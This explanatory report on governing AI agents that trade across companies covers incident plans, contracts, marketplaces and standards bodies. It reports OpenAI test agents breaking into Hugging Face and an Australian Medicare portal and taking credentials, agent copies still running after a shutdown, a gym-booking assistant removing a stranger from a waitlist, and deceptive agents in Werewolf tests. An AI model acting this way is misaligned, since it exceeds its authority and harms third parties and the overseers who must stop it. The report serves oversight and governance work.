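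For four days after the disclosure, Hugging Face had a detailed picture of the intrusion but could not identify the culprit, which OpenAI had without knowing it. The companies could match their records because the stolen credentials appeared in both, serving as an accidental transaction identifier. The match would probably have taken longer if OpenAI's staff had wiped the account before copying its contents, or if Hugging Face had not recorded which credentials it replaced.

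Hugging Face could close off its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop the agents. OpenAI ended the active tests on 20 July. By 23 July it believed it had shut down the family of models behind most of the activity, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version. A company that asks a partner to stop an agent should therefore also ask how the partner knows that no copy is still running.

OpenAI could also have stopped the tests earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. On 27 June, for example, its staff traced an alert to agents in one of the tests and advised that there was no need to stop the run. A contract that let each side demand a stop would not have helped, because no outsider knew enough at that point to ask for one, and the staff who could see the problem had misjudged it.

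Outside review was also limited. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour, and they produced 91 pages. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Many of the key events fell in that week, so the choice is defensible, but it excluded the June alert, which OpenAI described in its own report. A party that holds the records can also decide which period an independent reviewer examines.

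### Eighty-three days before an email

The Australian case involved a much longer delay. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, a government agency, runs the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament, which date the access to early on 19 June, Australian time.

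OpenAI found the incident in a review of old test and training runs and had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later. It took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. On 10 September, it emailed an address where members of the public report security flaws. Services Australia's staff saw the email the following afternoon, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the incident nine days after the email.

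A rule that required notice within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the email to the agency forward by 26 days, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the intrusion. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the intrusion might have gone undiscovered without the email.

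Kwon explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also told the hearing that staff had seen the matter as a technical one and looked for technical counterparts. Both explanations are understandable, and people soon stop reading warnings from a company that sends one after every odd log entry. But OpenAI says the wait was a mistake, and Kwon testified that it now gives notice even when it has only partial information. It told the government of New South Wales about a later incident within 48 hours.

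The first notice was also inaccurate, despite the delay. In the September email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports a later OpenAI statement that lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The email may have been honest when OpenAI sent it, but an agency that relied on it could have put off replacing passwords that another organisation's agent had already seen. A first notice should separate what the sender has ruled out from what it has not yet checked, and the sender should correct it as soon as it learns more.

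In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, the company is reviewing tests dating back to November 2025 and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide by the time of the hearing.

A smaller Australian incident is closer to an ordinary transaction. ASD (2026), the agency that led the guidance examined earlier, described an AI assistant that a customer had asked to book gym classes. The assistant booked beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal. The assistant's user had an account and a legitimate reason to use the system. The person who lost a place had no dealings with the assistant, and only the gym could restore the place and explain what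 had happened. Two companies that plan for incidents should therefore also decide who informs other people affected by their agents.

### A minimum joint plan

Two companies with a contract can agree on much of this beforehand. The periods below are examples, and a company that trades perishable goods would need shorter ones.

| Subject | Minimum term |
|---|---|
| Contacts | Each company names a security contact who is on duty at all hours, a deputy, and a manager who can decide about orders. They test the contact details twice a year. |
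| Evidence | After a notice, each company keeps its messages, signed orders, receipts, access records, and the agent's version and instructions for 90 days. It copies them before it rebuilds or deletes anything. |
| Suspension | Each company may stop its own agent and block the other's at any time. If asked, it pauses its agent's dealings with the other company within an hour and confirms that no copy is still running. |
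| Open orders | Orders that have not shipped wait until both managers release them. For shipped orders, the contract states who pays for storage and return. |
| Notice | The first notice goes out within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion and lists what is still unknown. Updates follow every three days, and a written account within 30 days. |
| Other people affected | The company that holds the relationship with them tells them. |

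The suspension term lets a company request a pause, but not switch off the other company's agent. Few companies would give a trading partner that power, and anyone who stole the partner's credentials would have it too. Even a request for a pause can be abused, since a supplier that is losing a negotiation could report an invented incident to delay the buyer. The pause therefore covers only dealings between the two companies, and the buyer's agent can keep buying from others. The contract could also end a pause after a day unless the company that requested it has produced some evidence. A pause, like a revoked credential, leaves the agent's open offers in force.

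If the notice period starts at suspicion, the buyer's staff will spend time on warnings about incidents that turn out to be harmless. But starting it only at confirmation would let a company postpone the deadline by investigating slowly. A reasonable compromise is to start it when the company has a specific reason to think that its agent affected the other side. OpenAI's alert of 19 July would not have met that test, but the credentials it found on 20 July would have.

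National authorities may eventually belong on the contact list as well. The British minister for AI announced in a written statement to parliament that the government would set up a specialist capability for major incidents involving agents (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). It would be unlikely to cover smaller errors such as a duplicate order for servers.

### Why companies keep quiet

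Under the plan, companies would disclose information they normally protect. Besides price limits, an agent's logs may include other customers' data or quotes from competing suppliers, so the evidence term requires each company to keep its records but not to hand them over. If the companies have exchanged fingerprints, each can later prove that the records it produces are the originals. They could also appoint a reviewer who reads both companies' logs but reports only on the disputed order. Both companies should have a say in which dates the reviewer examines.

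Liability is harder to deal with, because a prompt notice can read like an admission of fault, and a company's lawyers may prefer that it say nothing until they know what it might owe. OpenAI retained outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers, according to its report. In American litigation, such an arrangement can help keep an investigation's findings from the other side, although OpenAI chose to publish a detailed account.

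A contract can make companies less afraid to report incidents by stating that a notice is not an admission of fault. It should not also excuse the damage, because a company could then escape any claim just by giving notice. The contract can also make late reporting more expensive. Suppose a supplier's agent overcharges a buyer by $1,000 a day. The supplier discovers this on the fifth day and has 24 hours to report it, but waits until the twenty-fifth. The contract could require the supplier to repay in full the $19,000 overcharged after the deadline, even if its liability is otherwise capped.

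A penalty for late notice also gives companies a reason not to look for errors. OpenAI found the Medicare incident only because it reviewed old runs, and under such a clause a company that skipped that review would owe nothing extra. The contract could require regular checks of past transactions, or set lower damages for errors that a company finds and reports itself.

Governments are considering a similar bargain. On 10 November, Australia accepted 18 recommendations from its review of the Medicare incident. The recommendations call for officials to consider reporting deadlines but do not yet create a duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, from the news aggregator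 HeadTopics.

These terms don't bind a sales agent that the procurement agent has just found on the open web. The procurement agent's owner has no named contact to call, and after an incident it will probably do what OpenAI did and write to whatever address it can find. A company that lets strangers' agents use its systems should at least publish a security address and have somebody check it more than once a day.

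## What can stand in for a common owner

A company that publishes a security contact address gives strangers a way to report a problem, but it can't stop a stranger's agent or make the agent's owner pay for damage. Inside one firm, management routinely does both. It decides which agents may take part, sets their rules, monitors them and suspends any that misbehave. When two departments disagree over an order, a manager decides who is right and can move money from one budget to the other.

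Between companies these are six separate jobs, and one body doesn't have to do them all.

### Six jobs, four candidates

The table compares four possible substitutes for a common owner. A voluntary standards community here means a group that maintains a shared protocol or technical standard that anyone may adopt.

| Job | Contract between the firms | Marketplace or payment network | Voluntary standards community | Public regulator |
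|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit agents | Each firm picks its partners | The operator approves members | Anyone who follows the standard can take part | It can require a licence |
| Set rules | The firms negotiate them | The operator writes them, and members take them or leave | Members agree on them, often slowly | The law binds firms that never agreed to it |
| Monitor | Each firm sees its own side | The operator sees all dealings on its own system | Usually nobody does | It relies mostly on reports after the event |
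| Suspend | Each firm can block the other, but only for itself | The operator can cut an agent off from every member | It can withdraw a seal of approval, but the agent keeps running | It can order a stop within its own country |
| Settle disputes | An arbitrator or a court | The operator's own process | Nobody, unless the dispute is about the standard | Courts decide, since regulators seldom handle single orders |
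| Compensate | The firm at fault, if it has the money | Held payments, deposits or refunds | Nobody | Fines normally go to the state |

Suppose the buyer pays $16,000 for eight servers and the supplier never ships them. With only a contract, the buyer can sue, which may not be worth the cost if the supplier is abroad or insolvent. The buyer can also block the supplier's agent, but that doesn't warn the next buyer. A marketplace that holds payments until delivery can return the $16,000.

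A deposit gives weaker protection. If the supplier has ten open orders of that size and a deposit of $20,000, the deposit covers one eighth of what buyers could lose. The operator could limit the total value of a new supplier's open orders to the size of its deposit, though this would also hold back small honest suppliers.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes how, long before governments regulated commerce, traders enforced rules by keeping records of past conduct and forming clubs that could exclude people. This works when a cheat can't return under another name, but an agent's owner often can.

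Hadfield and Koh also ask whether an agent that broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist for good. If the supplier has since replaced the faulty model, a permanent record describes software that no longer exists. A record that expires after a year gives a second chance to a repaired agent, but also to a dishonest owner. A marketplace could keep separate records for the agent and its owner, and let only the agent's expire.

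A standards community does few of these jobs, but the other candidates depend on its work. A marketplace, for example, can't compare offers that arrive in fifty formats. Only the regulator has power over companies that never agreed to its rules. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents may need something like an occupational licence to work in law, finance or critical infrastructure, and that the rules might confine some agents to approved platforms. But a national licence would do little about a sales agent run from another country.

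Public rules for one organisation can also become contract terms for another. The Australian Government's addendum to its AI technical standard tells agencies to monitor their whole agentic system, including any agents in external systems. An agency can monitor a supplier's agent that closely only if the supplier agrees.

### Terms and the systems that apply them

Reid and colleagues divide federated governance into two layers. The agreement layer is what the companies promise each other, including how they must configure their agents, how they will settle disputes and who bears which losses. The infrastructure layer is the shared technology, including message formats, protocols, and the systems that check identities, reject faulty messages and watch for patterns across all the agents.

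The agreement and infrastructure layers are each weak without the other. If the agreement gives the buyer a day to withdraw, the supplier's warehouse may still ship within the hour unless a system holds the order. But if the agreement doesn't mention withdrawal, the companies will argue about whether the buyer may cancel an order that the system is holding. Reid and colleagues list a shared vocabulary under agreement when they discuss misunderstandings and under infrastructure when they discuss unauthorised deals. The overlap makes sense because somebody has to define "quantity" and software has to refuse an order that omits the unit.

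For the server purchase, a marketplace might use terms like these. The figures are only examples.

| Subject | Sample term in the agreement | What the marketplace's systems do |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | "The buyer owes nothing on an order that its signing service has not signed." | Reject unsigned orders |
| Meaning | "Quantity is the number of single servers. Prices include delivery but not tax." | Reject an order with an empty unit or tax field |
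| Withdrawal | "Either side may withdraw from an order above $5,000 within 24 hours. After the first withdrawal in a month, each one costs 2 per cent of the price." | Hold the payment, and release the order to the warehouse after 24 hours |
| Suspension | "The operator may suspend an agent for 72 hours on reasonable suspicion. A person reviews any appeal within one working day." | Block new orders, and keep open orders visible to both sides |
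| Loss | "Each company bears the cost of errors in its own systems, and so does the operator." | Pay refunds from held payments and deposits |

In the earlier example, a buyer's agent agrees to pay $16,000 after its limit has fallen to $10,000. If the signing service has not registered the change either, the order waits for 24 hours, during which the buyer's staff can withdraw it free of charge. If they don't notice the error, the buyer pays, because the error was in its own systems. After a day, the supplier knows whether the order will stand. A buyer that orders from three suppliers and cancels two of the orders pays $320 for the second cancellation, which gives it some reason not to do this regularly.

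Two firms with a contract but no marketplace have no operator to run these systems for them. Each can run its own signing service, and together they can hire a neutral company to hold payments and keep the shared log. A marketplace operator usually writes the terms and runs the systems, so it can act quickly, but it also reviews its own decisions.

Members may be unable to check some of the operator's decisions. Reid and colleagues recommend automatic pauses when agents together draw too heavily on a shared resource, and they want the exact triggers hidden so that agents can't stay just below them. A supplier whose agent is paused then can't tell whether the operator applied the trigger correctly. An outside auditor who knows the thresholds could check this without publishing them.

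### Trading partners in 1990

Companies had to solve a simpler version of the problem when they replaced paper orders and invoices with electronic data interchange (EDI), in which computers exchange messages in fixed formats. Courts had little experience of such orders, so trading partners usually signed a paper contract first. The American Bar Association published a model contract in 1990.

Under the model, an order has no effect until it is accessible on the recipient's computer. The recipient must then promptly return an acknowledgement, which is conclusive proof that the order arrived. The partners can also choose to require a separate acceptance, in which case the order creates no obligation until it is accepted. If a message arrives garbled and the recipient doesn't report it, the sender's record of the message prevails. Each partner is responsible for the mistakes of the network company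 it hires to carry its messages.

These terms would have helped with the two server quotes, where the supplier's log contained a second quote missing from the buyer's. The supplier would have had no acknowledgement for that quote, so it could not easily have held the buyer to it. The model is also a useful example of how to settle in advance whose record counts.

Nobody could expel a company from EDI as a whole. Either partner could end their agreement with 30 days' notice, but orders already placed remained in force. Large retailers used their buying power to impose stricter discipline, making EDI a condition of doing business and often charging suppliers for faulty messages. A small buyer had no such leverage over a large supplier.

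The analogy with EDI fails in negotiation, where agents are most useful. An EDI program usually filled in an order that people had already negotiated. It could send the wrong quantity, but it couldn't flatter, bluff or invent a deadline. Terms about acknowledgement and acceptance therefore work for the last step of an agents' negotiation, where one side commits to a definite order, but they help little with the messages before it.

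### How browser makers expel a certificate authority

A browser accepts a bank website's certificate only if it can trace the certificate to an authority on a trusted list. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each maintain such a list and set conditions for joining it, including regular audits and prompt reports of errors. Browser makers and certificate authorities agree on many technical rules in an industry forum, but each browser maker decides for itself which authorities to trust.

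Expulsion can put a company out of business. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. The browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and within weeks it was bankrupt. Google was gentler in 2024 with Entrust, an authority that had repeatedly broken the rules. Chrome stopped trusting new Entrust certificates that November but accepted older ones until they expired, so websites had time to switch. A marketplace could likewise block new orders to a careless supplier but let it complete those it already has.

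Chrome also requires certificate authorities to enter new certificates in public logs, where a bank can look for certificates that someone else has obtained in its name. A similar log of agents' credentials would let a company find an agent that falsely claims to represent it. Competitors could also use the log to see which companies had just started using purchasing agents.

There are good reasons to doubt that agents could have an equivalent list. A certificate authority mainly confirms that an applicant controls a web domain, and outsiders can often prove its mistakes. Whether a sales agent misled a buyer about delivery is much more open to argument. A valid certificate also doesn't show that a website's owner is honest, and many fraudulent shops have one.

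Browser makers also have unusual power because almost everyone reaches the web through a few browsers. But agents can contact each other with ordinary web requests, without approval from any program in between. The companies that supply agents could come closest to the browser makers' position if they shipped their products with a common list of trusted identity issuers, though people who run their own agents could still change the list.

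### What standards bodies had settled by late 2026

The US government has so far mostly encouraged others to write the standards. *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), from ANSI, the organisation that coordinates US standards, lists the initiative's aims as supporting industry-led standards, helping communities maintain open-source protocols, and funding or conducting research on agent security and identity. NIST is concerned that innovators could otherwise face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". None of these aims includes a body that could suspend an agent or compensate a buyer.

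The ten principles NIST published in October cover only some of the questions that Booth and colleagues raised in February about revocation and organisational boundaries. The principles do not designate an issuer whose identities every company would accept, and the practice guide is still to come.

The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts both MCP and A2A, so companies know who maintains the specifications. The foundation can reject a bad proposal for the next version of A2A, but it doesn't run the agents that use the protocol. It therefore can't stop a dishonest sales agent from using the current version, just as the people who maintain the email standards can't close a spammer's account.

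A common protocol doesn't guarantee that different vendors' products will work together. Reid and colleagues warned in August that vendors might adopt different identity standards, or implement the same one differently, and that no one was clearly responsible for connecting them. A marketplace can solve this for its members by choosing one system. Outside the marketplace, a buyer and a supplier have no assurance that they chose the same one.

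### Two ways onto the open web

Reid and colleagues describe two opposite approaches for a company whose agent will deal with unfamiliar agents from other organisations. The company can restrict what its agent can do, or give it a broad role and rely on voluntary standards to establish trust.

Under the first option, the procurement agent could visit unknown websites and bring back prices, but it could not place orders, see the budget or use the company's email. A person or a marketplace would handle the purchase. Reid and colleagues give the example of Buddy, an agent with the narrow role of helping customers of the Australian hardware chain Bunnings choose products. Testers can check such limits by taking the place of the language model and trying to get around them. A company can adopt this option without anyone else's cooperation, but it may lose a bargain if the price expires before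 a person looks at it.

The second option would let the agent make its own deals. The agent would have to access shared services such as identity registries, find other agents that use the same standards, and verify that they do. Reid and colleagues call this polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities operate in one domain and none is in charge.

Most of the technical standards for this already exist, and the main thing missing is an issuer that enough companies trust. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one filled for websites by Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that issues free certificates automatically and helped make encrypted connections almost universal. They say nobody has both the standing and the funding to build an equivalent for agents, and suggest that a government-funded standards body might be best placed to do it.

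Let's Encrypt had two advantages that a new issuer for agents would lack. First, its software can test whether an applicant controls a website, for example by having the applicant publish a particular file there. No comparable test shows that an agent has a company's authority to buy servers. Second, an established certificate authority vouched for Let's Encrypt at the start, so existing browsers accepted its certificates. An issuer for agents would have to persuade thousands of companies, one at a time, to trust it.

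Other services are missing too. An issuer that withdraws a credential has no reliable way to tell every stranger who might check it. Reputation systems have to resist fake customers, and language models that summarise the reviews tend to give praise more weight than criticism. Reid and colleagues knew of no working system that had solved both problems.

No one can order all the agents to stop. If an attacker alters a tool that agents at dozens of companies use, the registry that lists the tool can remove it, but the altered tool may already have passed instructions to agents on other platforms. Several operators would have to act at once to stop those agents, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted other people's business on a mistaken suspicion.

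Without these services, agents have to judge strangers by their behaviour, and the evidence suggests they do it badly. Reid and colleagues cite a test based on the game Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy. Agents in the deceiver's role won 70 per cent of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. In another experiment, one persuasive dishonest agent reduced a group's accuracy in debates by 10 to 40 percentage points. Dealing with a supplier differs from playing a game that rewards lying, but an agent that trusts liars in a game is poorly suited to an open-ended role among strangers.

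For now, most companies would be wise to start with the restricted role and expand it as a counterparty proves more about itself. The procurement agent might ask anyone for a price, spend up to $500 by card with a seller whose legal name it has checked, and place larger orders only on a marketplace. Reid and colleagues recommend a written policy of this kind, with limits on exposure and conditions for withdrawing.

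One company's caution does little to change the open web. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "permeability" for how easily events can spread between agents' markets and the ordinary economy, and stresses that no single actor controls it. The paper suggests partly separate markets, perhaps with their own currency, so that a crash among agents would not spread immediately to the ordinary economy.

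The separation can't be complete, as they acknowledge, because the supplier wants real money and the buyer wants real servers. The main control would be a limit or delay on exchanging one currency for the other. Somebody would have to operate that exchange, so the proposal would still need an intermediary.

### People without a security department

A household has nobody to write a policy on exposure limits. After the gym assistant removed a stranger from a waiting list, ASD gave individuals much the same advice as organisations: keep agents to low-risk tasks and approve what they do. The advice is sensible, but a gym booking already looks like a low-risk task. The person who asked for it had little reason to think anyone else's place was at risk, and approving every click would take longer than booking the class themselves.

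It would be fairer to give each duty to whoever can carry it out. Users know what they want, and can set a spending limit and keep the agent out of their work and medical accounts. The agent's provider knows the software's weaknesses. It can set cautious defaults, keep a readable record of what the agent did, cancel the agent's access everywhere after a breach, and make the agent ask before taking an action that affects another person.

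Only the platform can enforce its own rules. If members may book up to a week ahead, the gym's server should refuse any booking made further ahead than that, whether a person or an agent makes it. ASD advises online services to check users' identities and scan their software for vulnerabilities, which would also help against human cheats.

These duties are harder to assign when someone installs an open-source agent such as OpenClaw at home. Volunteers may have written the software, a company supplies the language model, and the user chose the settings. The user then takes on most of the provider's duties, which an experienced programmer might manage but most people can't. This makes protection outside the agent more important. The bank can limit the card and the gym can enforce its rules without knowing anything about the software.

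The law may not hold the user responsible for everything either. Hadfield and Koh consider requiring every agent that makes contracts to have a registered person or company answerable for all its actions. They point out that few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent, and that users will give agents increasingly general instructions.

They also raise the possibility of treating agents as legal persons, like companies, with assets that a court can seize. If an agent with $100 caused a $16,000 loss, the victim would still be $15,900 short, so such a law would probably need to require insurance or a minimum balance. Treating agents as legal persons would also let careless owners shield their own money from claims.

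People with better agents may also crowd out everyone else. If the gym gives places to whoever asks first, members without a fast agent will rarely get into a popular class. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency to bid for shared resources. The gym could give each member ten points a month. A clever agent might spend its owner's points more shrewdly, but it would have no more points to spend than any other agent. They concede that this still leaves out people who have no agent to bid for them. The gym would therefore need to let members bid by hand.

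### How much power to give an intermediary

Marketplaces and payment networks can do more of the missing common owner's jobs than anyone else. This worries their critics, because an operator that can refund a buyer or cut off a cheating seller can also raise its fees, favour its own products or cut off a competitor.

Supporters of strong intermediaries can argue that a rule without enforcement mostly restrains the honest. A supplier can break a voluntary standard and keep trading, whereas a large marketplace can immediately cut it off from customers there. Tomašev and colleagues want regulators to be able to punish bad actors and revoke credentials, and they raise the possibility of outlawing dealings with unregistered agents. Such a law would prevent a seller expelled from one marketplace from simply cheating people elsewhere, but it would also shut out harmless agents that no issuer was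 willing to register.

Reputation is one source of lock-in, because a supplier with 5,000 successful orders on one marketplace starts with no record on another. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a marketplace could issue a verifiable credential for the supplier's record, which the supplier could show to buyers elsewhere. But the marketplace has little reason to help a good supplier leave, so a law or the supplier's contract may have to require it to issue the credential.

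Fair procedures can prevent some wrongful exclusions. A European Union regulation of 2019 required online marketplaces to give a business seller reasons when they suspended it, and normally 30 days' notice before they ended its account. Separating suspension from expulsion also suits agents. An agent that closes 24 deals an hour can do great damage in 30 days, so the marketplace operator should be able to suspend it immediately, but expulsion can wait until someone independent of the operator has heard the appeal.

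When everyone depends on a single operator, its failures also stop everyone. Suppose a marketplace is unavailable 0.5 per cent of the time, or about 44 hours a year. A buyer that can use either of two such marketplaces would find both unavailable for only about 13 minutes a year if their failures were independent. They often won't be, because both may rely on the same cloud company or identity issuer. The buyer also has to learn two sets of rules, and its suppliers have to pay two deposits.

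Competition between intermediaries can make them too lenient, since a marketplace that rarely suspends anyone may attract more sellers. A public regulator could set minimum grounds for suspension and require operators to keep buyers' payments separate from their own money. Hadfield and Koh leave open whether public or private bodies should license and regulate agents. Private regulators may adapt faster as agents change, but one that depends on marketplaces for its fees will be tempted to approve of those marketplaces.

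The value of an intermediary also depends on how well the two companies know each other. On a marketplace that takes 5 per cent, the commission on a $16,000 order is $800. That may be cheap for a buyer that has never heard of the supplier and wants its money back if nothing arrives. Two companies that have traded for ten years could copy the marketplace's terms into their own contract and pay someone a smaller fee to hold the money.
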